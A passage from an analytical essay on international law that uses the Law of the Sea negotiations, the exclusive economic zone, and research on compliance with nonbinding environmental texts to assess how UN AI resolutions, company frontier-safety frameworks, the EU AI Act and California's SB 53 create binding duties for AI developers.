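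The method gave the chairs a great deal of power, and it could go wrong. In 1977 the chair of the seabed committee, Paul Engo of Cameroon, issued wording that the head of the American delegation, Elliot Richardson, called fundamentally unacceptable. Later talks repaired much of the damage. But a delegation could let a chair's draft stand without agreeing to it, so nobody could be sure until the end how firm the apparent agreement was.

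The delegates also treated the treaty as a package deal, in which no state had accepted any part until it accepted everything. Many coastal states wanted a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles instead of the traditional three, and control of fishing much further out. But a 12-mile limit would have put more than a hundred straits, including Gibraltar, inside national waters. In the main trade, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the wider limits in return for a right of passage through straits, which their submarines and aircraft needed. Developing countries, including some with no coast, wanted a seabed authority that would share the proceeds of mining.

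Package deals let governments give way on matters they care less about. They also make each part depend on the rest. In April 1982 Koh warned that amending one part could have "drastic implications for the whole" (United Nations, 1982). The final treaty allows no reservations unless an article expressly permits them, so a state could not accept the navigation rules and leave out those on the seabed.

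### The vote of 30 April 1982

By 1980 the text was nearly complete. President Reagan took office in January 1981, and his administration suspended American agreement to the draft while it reviewed the seabed part. The administration returned a year later with six objectives. A group of eleven mostly Western countries, including Canada and Australia, tried to broker a compromise.

The United Nations' *181st Plenary meeting* (1982) records how the attempt at consensus ended, in a twenty-minute meeting on the morning of 30 April. Álvaro de Soto of Peru, speaking for the Group of 77, said that the latest proposals went considerably further than his group would have liked, but that it would accept them if the conference adopted the treaty by consensus. Koh then read out a letter from the head of the American delegation asking for "a recorded vote by roll call". Canada still commended the eleven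 countries' proposals, and the American delegate said they deserved careful consideration. Koh answered that he wished the United States had been more favourable to them a few weeks earlier.

Later that day the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Report on the Participation by the IOC Representative in the Eleventh Session* (1982) lists the opponents as Israel, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela. Turkey and Venezuela had boundary disputes with neighbours and disliked the ban on reservations, while Israel objected to the package's resolution on national liberation movements. Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, whose companies had mining plans, abstained. So did the Soviet bloc, which thought the terms for early investors favoured Western firms.

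In July, Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he praised the navigation rules and objected only to the seabed part, which he said would discourage mining, force companies to hand over private technology, and let amendments bind the United States without its approval. He also pointed out that the states that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60 percent of the world's output. Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982) reported that the decision disturbed some mining companies.

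De Soto's offer shows that his group, which held the majority, would have accepted worse terms to get consensus. But even if the United States had stayed silent that day, it would not have been bound without ratifying the treaty, which takes the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

### Twelve years, and a rewritten part

In December 1982, 117 states signed the convention on the first day. It needed 60 ratifications, which took until November 1993, and nearly all of them came from developing countries. Those countries were about to become responsible for a seabed authority without the countries that had the money and the mining companies. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany had already made their own agreement on seabed mining in September 1982, which other states at the conference strongly condemned.

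In 1990 the UN Secretary-General began informal talks to rescue the treaty. They led to a companion agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. The agreement dropped the compulsory transfer of technology and the limits on production. It let groups of states with large interests in mining block decisions in the council, and it guaranteed a council seat to the country with the largest economy, if that country joined. It prevails where it conflicts with the 1982 text. The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994.

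The negotiators also gave an Assembly decision direct legal effect. Under Article 7 of the agreement, states that had consented to its adoption in the Assembly would apply it provisionally from that November unless they opted out in writing. A government's consent in the Assembly could therefore bind it without ratification, but only because a treaty text provided for this in advance. None of the UN's AI resolutions has such a clause.

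Most industrial countries then joined, including Germany, Japan and Britain, as did China and Russia. The United States signed the 1994 agreement and took part provisionally until 1998, but it has not joined, even though the other members rewrote the disputed part largely to meet its objections. A Senate committee approved accession in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

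### The zone that became law before the treaty did

One part of the package, the exclusive economic zone, had not needed the treaty. In this zone, a coastal state controls the fish and minerals out to 200 nautical miles, while other countries keep their freedom to sail and fly through. Chile and Peru had claimed 200 miles of sea in 1947. At the conference's 1974 session, Japan, whose fleets fished off other countries' coasts, was almost alone in opposing the idea. By 1977 Japan had adopted a 200-mile fishing limit, as had the United States, the Soviet Union and most of western Europe.

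In February 1982, two months before the conference adopted the convention, the International Court of Justice said that the exclusive economic zone could be regarded as part of modern international law. It went further in a dispute between Libya and Malta over the seabed between them. Both states had signed the convention, but it was not yet in force. The International Court of Justice (1985) held it "incontestable" that state practice had made the zone, with its rule that entitlement depends on distance from the coast, part of customary law.

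The same judgment shows how much evidence the Court requires before it finds a rule. The two sides had submitted more than 70 agreements on seabed boundaries, many of which used a line equally distant from both coasts. The judges called this impressive evidence that the method often gave a fair result, but said it did not prove that states had a duty to use the method.

The United States helped confirm the exclusive economic zone as customary law while refusing to join the treaty. In March 1983 Reagan proclaimed an American zone. His proclamation states that international law already recognises such zones (Reagan Library, 1983). In a statement the same day, he accepted the convention's rules on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation, but called deep seabed mining "a lawful exercise of the freedom of the high seas", open to all nations (Reagan Library, 1983).

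Koh argued in December 1982 that a state could not claim the treaty's rights while refusing its duties, because the compromises formed a whole. Iran declared on signing that only parties would enjoy the new right of passage through straits. The American position has prevailed for the economic zone, since a right that exists as custom does not depend on the treaty. States agree less on matters outside the core rule. China holds that foreign military surveillance in its zone needs its consent, and the United States disagrees.

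### Mining under an American licence

The seabed dispute was largely theoretical for forty years, because mining was not profitable. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which told federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining under the 1980 law, including in international waters. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission from the US government. Two other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already held exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority, which the convention set up.

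The Authority's council opened an inquiry into whether its contractors had broken their obligations. The two subsidiaries sued the Authority in the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal, the chamber's first contested case. The chamber made provisional orders on 18 July 2026 without deciding the merits. The council then extended a disputed exploration contract and postponed the long-awaited mining rules, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. *Tiefseebergbau* (2026), a German news agency report, confirms that the Authority's yearly session ended without agreement on those rules. More than 40 governments want a moratorium on deep-sea mining until scientists know more about the damage, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

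The American process has moved faster. A second company, Deep Sea Minerals, cleared an early stage in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). By September the US ocean agency, NOAA, had certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first such certification since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued over the certification, saying NOAA had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports that the company expects NOAA to decide on both its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December.

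Whether this breaks international law depends on custom, since the treaty does not bind the United States. Supporters of the Authority can cite the American vote for the 1970 declaration and the convention's roughly 170 parties. The United States can answer that it attached its own reading to that vote, passed a mining law in 1980, refused the treaty because of its seabed mining provisions and called mining a high-seas freedom in 1983. This record would be close to a textbook persistent objection, except that the United States took part provisionally in the Authority's system from 1994 to 1998. The American case is helped by the country's place in the small group of specially affected states, whose practice a court would look at first. Even with the gap in its objection, the United States probably has the stronger case on whether it must go through the Authority, but not on sovereignty over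 the seabed, which the 1980 law itself disclaims.

The convention can still make things harder for an American licence holder, because its parties must not recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its system. This could cause difficulty for Allseas, whose ship The Metals Company used for test mining, since it is based in Switzerland, which is a party. A refinery or buyer in a member country could face the same difficulty.

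### A second attempt at consensus

Governments have continued to use the conference's methods. In 1995 they adopted by consensus an agreement on fish stocks that cross national limits, and the United States ratified it even though it had not joined the law of the sea convention.

In June 2023 states also adopted by consensus an agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, although Russia dissociated itself from the consensus. The High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker* dates the sixtieth ratification to 19 September 2025 and entry into force to 17 January 2026. By late September 2026 the agreement had 100 parties, after Germany, Canada, Australia and three others joined in a single week, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). The United States has signed but not ratified it.

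This agreement entered into force about two and a half years after its adoption, while the 1982 convention took twelve. It also requires parties to share benefits from the genetic material of deep-sea organisms, which few countries have the ships and laboratories to collect. But the negotiators left the details of payment to later meetings of the parties.

They also built the gentleman's agreement into the treaty. The parties should decide on protected areas by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can declare that efforts to reach consensus are exhausted, and three-quarters can then adopt the measure. One government can therefore no longer block a decision, but a state that objects on certain listed grounds can opt out of the measure without leaving the treaty.

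### Which rules hardened

| Rule | What states were doing before 1982 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 200-mile economic zone | Dozens claimed 200-mile limits, including the main maritime powers | Custom by 1985 |
| No sovereignty over the deep seabed | No state had claimed any | Accepted even in the American mining law |
| Mining only through an international authority | Nobody mined; several Western states had passed their own licensing laws | Binds parties to the convention; the United States rejects it |
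| Compulsory transfer of mining technology | No practice | Dropped in 1994 before any company had to comply |

Rules that matched what states already did became binding early, and the United States accepted them without joining the treaty. Rules that required technologically advanced states to share or to submit to an authority did not bind those states until they had rewritten the rules, and then bound the United States only provisionally, until 1998. This pattern also fits the economic incentives. When one country closed its waters to foreign fleets, its neighbours had a stronger reason to close theirs, so the custom spread. Japan's reversal shows how much a country could lose by holding out.

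The 200-mile limits spread because each coastal state gained by claiming one, but AI safety duties mostly put the adopting country at a disadvantage. If one government makes its companies delay a model for testing, companies elsewhere gain time on them. The EU already requires testing, so a testing duty has more state practice behind it than the seabed mining rules had in 1982. But governments lack a similar incentive to adopt one unless they come to fear an accident more than falling behind.

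Resolution 78/265's recognition that countries have distinct approaches to regulation is the part of the UN's AI texts most like the exclusive economic zone. Every government already claims the authority to regulate AI and none wants to lose it, so that authority could easily become settled law. This would not make anyone safer by itself, because governments would be allowed to regulate AI but not required to.

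An international body that licensed frontier models would resemble the Seabed Authority, and the American objections of February 2026 to a UN role in strategically important technology are similar to those of 1982. Access to models, chips and training for poorer countries, the subject of resolution 78/311, resembles the transfer of mining technology. The United States can support that help as long as it is voluntary, as it did in 2024. It would probably resist a treaty that made the help compulsory, as it did in 1982.

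The analogy fails most clearly over what states can trade. In the 1970s the navies of the two superpowers needed passage through other countries' straits, so even small coastal states had something to bargain with. AI involves no such territorial claims, and most governments control nothing that an American or Chinese developer needs to train a model. A few do, such as the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but those governments bargain directly with Washington or Beijing and have little need for a conference of 193 states. Large markets such as the EU can also set conditions for selling there without a treaty.

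A missing power would also matter more for AI than for seabed mining. If the United States licenses nodule mining on its own, the parties to the convention lose some metal and suffer damage to a shared environment, but their rules still work among themselves. A single untested AI model that helps someone start a pandemic could harm people in every country that had kept the rules.

The 1994 compromise was also easier because metal prices were low and no company was mining the seabed, so governments gave up little when they rewrote the rules. But companies already earn money from frontier AI, and they can tell their governments what each AI rule would cost them.

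## Whether states and companies follow nonbinding texts, and how such texts enter domestic law

A nonbinding text can also change behaviour without becoming law, if governments and companies follow it. Since the 1990s, political scientists and lawyers have studied how often this happens, mostly in environmental policy. For AI, the best evidence so far concerns companies, because governments have asked them for specific promises and researchers have checked the results.

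### What a high compliance rate can hide

*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) distinguishes compliance, which means that a state's conduct matches its promise, from effectiveness, which means that the promise changed the conduct. A country that promises to cut a pollutant by 30 percent when it already plans to cut it by 40 can comply without the promise having any effect.

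In *Enforcing International Law*, Victor counted more than 140 environmental agreements among groups of countries, about two dozen of which scholars had studied closely. Where anyone had measured compliance with binding commitments, it was high and often perfect. This is puzzling because hardly any of the agreements had rigorous monitoring or tough penalties.

Victor's main explanation is that the commitments were shallow. In 1985, for example, European governments signed a protocol to cut emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, to 30 percent below 1980 levels. They had eight years, but several met the target almost immediately because they were already cleaning up the air in their cities. Similarly, the United States championed a 1972 treaty against dumping highly radioactive waste at sea after banning the practice at home.

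States choose which promises to make, so the promises on record are disproportionately ones they meant to keep anyway, which is a selection effect. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) made this argument against scholars who had inferred from high compliance that enforcement hardly mattered. If governments have mostly made easy promises, their record doesn't show how they would treat hard ones.

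Selection doesn't explain everything, though. Victor also describes countries that took costly steps they would probably not have taken alone. Most rich democracies phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer faster than the Montreal Protocol required, because their own voters cared about the problem. Developing countries joined in after a fund began paying them nearly $1 billion to cover the cost. Russia openly broke the rules and changed course only in response to compensation and the threat of trade sanctions.

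The testing passage in resolution 78/265 is such a shallow commitment that a government can do nothing and still claim to comply. Even full compliance would therefore not show whether the resolution had made AI safer.

### Binding and nonbinding commitments compared

*The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) collects 14 case studies from eight areas of environmental policy, including whaling, air pollution and the chemicals procedure that later became the Rotterdam Convention. Several cases allow comparison of binding and nonbinding commitments on the same subject.

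In 1988 European governments signed a binding protocol to freeze their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which come from cars and power stations. Twelve of them also signed a nonbinding declaration promising cuts of about 30 percent by 1998. They were willing to promise more when missing the target would not break the law, and several did miss it.

The North Sea is the other well-known case, and *Compliance with Environmental Treaties* (1997), a commentary on the project's findings, discusses both. West Germany proposed a conference of ministers in 1983, when the existing pollution bodies were moving slowly. According to OSPAR's *International Conferences on the Protection of the North Sea*, the aim was to put political pressure behind existing agreements, not to write new ones. At their second conference, in 1987, the ministers declared that by 1995 they would halve the amount of nutrients and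 certain toxic substances reaching sensitive waters.

Most countries met the declaration's phosphorus target but missed its nitrogen target. Sewage works can remove phosphorus at a limited number of sites, while nitrogen washes off farmland, and governments were reluctant to confront farmers. Both targets had the same legal status, so the difference came from cost and political resistance.

Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared international norms on the North Sea, European air pollution and fisheries subsidies. They confirmed that governments agree on ambitious norms more easily in nonbinding bodies, but found that binding bodies were generally better at implementing them. Part of that advantage came from intrusive review, which a nonbinding body can also set up if its members want it.

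*Commitment and Compliance* (2000), which Dinah Shelton edited for a broader project sponsored by the American Society of International Law, examines nonbinding norms on the environment, trade and finance, human rights, and arms control. It finds that governments follow some of these norms about as well as treaties and ignore others, depending on factors such as how clear the norm is and whether an institution follows up on it. The cases were not a random sample, so they could not produce a general compliance rate. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* still describes the studies comparing treaties with nonbinding norms as equivocal.

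A consensus text from another UN body had little reported effect without follow-up or pressure. In 2010 the World Health Assembly adopted a voluntary code that discourages rich countries from actively recruiting doctors and nurses from poor countries with severe shortages. Researchers interviewed officials and other experts in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States eleven months later, and again after four years. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports nearly the same result both times, with most interviewees knowing of no significant policy change caused by the code. Interviews can miss slow or indirect effects, but four years is a fair test for a text that asked governments to change their recruitment rules.

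A treaty would not necessarily have worked. Steven Hoffman, a Canadian health lawyer, led a ten-year review of research on whether treaties achieve their aims. He explains in Democracy Without Borders that his team found 224 quantitative evaluations and pooled the results of the 82 stronger ones. The review, published in 2022, found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Only trade and finance treaties consistently succeeded.

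Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that policymakers could make treaties on subjects such as the environment more effective by adding enforcement mechanisms, the only feature of treaty design that looked capable of this. They also found that the treaties that did work had changed behaviour more through socialisation, in which officials adopt the norms of the group they deal with, than through long legal processes.

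The review did not compare treaties with nonbinding texts, so it can't show which form works better. But it weakens the assumption that turning resolution 78/265 into a treaty would by itself change what AI developers do. If treaties work mainly through socialisation, a yearly UN meeting on AI could have some of the same effect without a treaty, but the evidence for that is indirect.

### Why governments choose the weaker form

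Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer, two American law professors, argued in *International Soft Law* (2010) that choosing nonbinding rules can serve every party. Sometimes states only need a common standard, such as which side of the road to drive on, and nobody gains by departing from it, so a binding treaty would add nothing. Sometimes they expect circumstances to change and want a rule they can adjust quickly. Guzman and Meyer also count the nonbinding rulings of tribunals and expert committees as soft law, which governments accept as a by-product of creating those bodies.

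Their least obvious explanation, which they call loss avoidance, is that a state that breaks a binding rule loses more in reputation than other states gain. Suppose that with each breach of a treaty, the violator loses 10 in reputation and the others gain 6 in useful information about whom to trust, a net loss of 4 for the group. Each breach also does 20 of real damage, and there would be ten breaches under a nonbinding text. If making the text binding prevents one breach, the group avoids 20 of damage but loses 36 on the other nine. If it prevents three, the group avoids 60 and loses 28. States should then choose a treaty only when they expect the damage it prevents to exceed the net loss from the remaining breaches.

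Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack, writing in the Minnesota Law Review the same year, thought that accounts like this assume too much harmony. They argue that when powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs, governments use soft law to counter hard law and vice versa. Their main example is the transatlantic dispute over genetically modified food, in which the United States relied on WTO rules and the EU promoted more precautionary standards in other bodies.

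Both accounts fit parts of the AI record. Agreeing on shared vocabulary is close to a coordination problem, and fast-changing technology is a good reason to keep a text adjustable. But Britain argued that no binding duty existed because the UN's cyber norms were nonbinding, which is the kind of move Shaffer and Pollack describe. A duty to delay a frontier model puts some burden on the model's home country and mostly protects others, so it belongs among the disputes they had in mind.

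### Driftnets: obedience with a trade threat behind it

The General Assembly's moratorium on driftnets is the standard example of states obeying a nonbinding UN text. In the 1980s, boats from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fished for squid in the North Pacific with nets up to about 50 kilometres long. The nets hung near the surface and also killed dolphins, seabirds and sharks. They caught salmon from American rivers too, so the American fishing industry joined conservation groups in opposing them.

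On 20 December 1991 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 46/215 without a vote. It called on states to halve large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by the end of June 1992 and stop it by the end of that year. The Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese fleets largely stopped on schedule. Rothwell's chapter in Shelton's book treats the ban as one of the project's main cases.

Consensus alone cannot explain this, because Taiwan has no seat in the Assembly and took no part in the decision. But Taiwan exported goods to the United States. The Pelly Amendment, a 1971 American law, let the president restrict imports from countries whose fishing undermined international conservation programmes, and in 1987 Congress linked it to driftnets. Another law, signed in November 1992, provided for port closures and bans on imports of fish and fishing equipment if a country's boats continued driftnet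 fishing after the deadline.

Japan had opposed a complete ban and proposed a milder text. It gave way in talks with Washington in late November 1991, about four weeks before the Assembly acted, and then co-sponsored the resolution. The resolution therefore recorded an agreement the main parties had already reached, as the 1985 sulphur protocol recorded programmes already under way, although Japan had agreed only under pressure.

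The resolution was still useful to the United States. In September 1991 a trade panel of the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, had ruled against a ban the United States had placed on Mexican tuna imports to protect dolphins. Another import ban that enforced a purely American standard could be challenged on the same grounds. After the resolution passed in December, the United States could say it was enforcing a standard that no member of the Assembly had opposed.

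The Assembly's resolution had not set a maximum length for nets, so American and European lawmakers used 2.5 kilometres, a figure from a 1989 treaty among South Pacific countries. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the European limit in 1993, in a dispute over a cancelled order for nets. Some Italian boats kept using longer nets in the Mediterranean, and the United States threatened Italy with sanctions in 1996. From 2002 the EU banned driftnets of any length for tuna, swordfish and similar species.

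An AI moratorium would lack several of these advantages. Driftnets are visible from patrol planes, squid boats have other ways to fish, and the country that most wanted the ban was also the largest market for the offenders' goods. For frontier AI, the United States would have to accept the rule itself before it could enforce it on others. The EU could threaten to close its market to untested models, but it would then lose access to them, which would be a greater loss than going without imported squid.

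### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO has done more than the General Assembly to find out what governments are doing with its text. It designed a Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about a country's AI laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure, which a national team completes with UNESCO's help. In 2025 UNESCO said that about 70 countries, a little over a third of its members, had started or finished the questionnaire. It has published reports for fewer countries, including Chile, Indonesia, Mexico and Morocco.

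A government can finish an assessment just by describing its situation, without changing anything, but some have gone further. In 2024 Chile, the first country to finish, updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. The bill sorts AI systems into levels of risk, an approach closer to the EU's AI Act than to UNESCO's principles.

UNESCO made the count itself and produces the reports jointly with the governments concerned, so neither is an independent check. The Global Index on Responsible AI (2024), which relied on researchers in 138 countries, is more independent. It concluded that having a national AI framework did not mean a country protected people from harm in practice.

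*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct check for frontier models. It reviews the laws, guidance and strategies of 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the study's definition, for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. The study codes duties to assess risk, such as South Korea's, as a separate category.

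The paper concludes that these jurisdictions' AI rules have become more similar in form but have diverged in legal force. This is what we would expect if governments had adopted the language of the international texts without accepting binding obligations. It doesn't prove that the texts were the source, since governments also copy each other.

### Company promises in Washington and Seoul

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numerical values that make a trained model work. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each up to the end of 2024.

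The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83 percent and Apple at 13 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Every company reported what its models could do, which is information it would also use in advertising.

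These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For most of the commitments, companies had not promised to publish proof, and there are good reasons to keep security arrangements secret. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, although several of them had no models that generate either. The two researchers who did the scoring initially disagreed on about a quarter of the marks, largely because the White House wording was vague.

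Companies made more precise promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest sentence, in which companies undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

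Companies were also to publish a safety framework explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that they had agreed to release their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by November 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including France's Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. IBM and Samsung had released documents that METR did not count as frameworks. In July 2026 Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

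Sixty percent of the companies kept the promise that was easiest to check, which was to publish a framework. The Seoul summit does not explain all of this, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that the Seoul commitments drew on them. But the summit probably did lead other companies to publish theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, around or after the deadline.

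Publishing a framework requires little of a company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Stelling and colleagues expected low scores from such a young field, but they also found that many companies say they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have kept their word.

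Companies have also changed their frameworks since publishing them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own announcements failed to identify 64 percent of the material changes by a strict standard and 30 percent by a lenient one. They left out 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of improvements.

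An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu settled the doubtful cases, so no second person independently checked the judgements. Repeated runs of the model gave very similar results, and the overall result is in the same direction as in other sources.

Anthropic made the most prominent of these changes in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. A pause by one company in a close race might only change which company builds more powerful models first, so the argument has some force, but it applied equally well in 2023.

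The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its panel of seven experts still gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade among the nine companies it rated. Anthropic and OpenAI say they support having the option to pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms.

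The Seoul text had no exception for competition. But no government at the summit could legally hold a company to it, and a company that sets its own thresholds can argue that it has never crossed one. This is the selection effect over time, since companies made the promise when the thresholds looked distant and rewrote it when their models approached them.

### From company frameworks to law

Two legislatures have since made parts of these promises binding. The EU did so first with its AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. EU governments and the European Parliament had agreed on these duties in December 2023, before the Seoul summit.

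The Act left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The code brought company frameworks into the EU system by requiring any developer that signs its safety chapter to write a framework, follow it, and give it and every update to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, so a developer that refuses must show the Commission that it meets them another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

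California's SB 53 draws more directly on company practice. The legislature's findings, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), state that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported enough. The legislature therefore required what the best of them were already doing. Since January 2026, a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. Developers above the computing threshold but with less revenue have lighter duties. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

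| Law | Whom it binds | Main safety duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on models with systemic risk | Any developer offering such a model in the EU | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Nobody by itself | Signatories write a framework and give it to the AI Office | None of its own; breaking it can expose a breach of the Act |
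| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework, follow it, report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| South Korea's AI law | Developers of the largest systems | Assess and reduce risks | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026. South Korea's government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year of its law. The EU also postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026. According to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August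 2028.

SB 53 makes a company answerable for breaking its own framework, but the company writes that framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore reduce its legal duty by rewriting the framework, as long as it explained why. Zhu points out that neither California nor the EU requires a list of what has changed, and proposes requiring one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)* notes that California's law also covers reporting and gives the state no authority over whether a company releases a model.

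Even so, legal deadlines seem to have had an effect that the Seoul promises did not. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European rules approached, though it judged many of them weak. Zhu describes a separate compliance document in which Anthropic promises to publish changes within thirty days, a promise that follows California's statute almost word for word.

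The OECD's definition of AI has spread more widely than any safety duty. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted its recommendation on AI in 2019, and Golpayegani and colleagues note that the G20, which includes China, based its own AI principles on that recommendation. Like the UN's texts, neither text is binding. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition to cover systems such as ChatGPT. It now describes AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or content, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

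The EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the Council of Europe's convention on AI all use nearly the same words as the OECD's definition of an AI system. In the AI Act, the definition helps determine which products the law covers, so a phrase from a nonbinding recommendation now helps determine whether a company has legal duties. The definition spread because it solved the kind of coordination problem that Guzman and Meyer describe. Lawmakers needed a definition, companies wanted the same one everywhere, and no one lost anything by adopting the OECD's. UNESCO could have supplied such a definition in 2021, but it expressly declined to settle on a single one in its Recommendation.

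None of the binding safety provisions in the table began as a UN consensus text. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation, and the European Parliament approved the final law eight days before the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265. California's legislature built on what companies were already doing. In the clearest case of borrowing, the UN took the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from an American executive order.

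The UN's texts could still influence countries that have yet to legislate. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. Drafters there can borrow from resolution 78/265 without US or Chinese approval. But the resolution contains no threshold, deadline or list of tests to copy, while the EU's code and California's statute offer thresholds and deadlines, though not a complete set of tests.

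## Whether consensus helps or blocks binding commitments on frontier AI

The binding duties on frontier AI developers in the EU, California and South Korea came from legislatures where a majority could outvote its opponents. UN bodies have mostly adopted AI texts by consensus, with no state objecting strongly enough to request a vote. Supporters hope that consensus will gradually draw the United States and China into binding rules, while critics think it guarantees that such rules will never be adopted.

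The two sides often have different arrangements in mind. The objection that any state has a veto applies fully only to bodies that must decide by consensus. The General Assembly can vote when consensus fails, as it did when it appointed the AI panel in February 2026.

### What consensus offers

Companies can respond to strict rules by moving to a permissive country. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) mentions this when explaining why so many people want a global response to AI. A rule that all 193 UN members accepted would remove that option.

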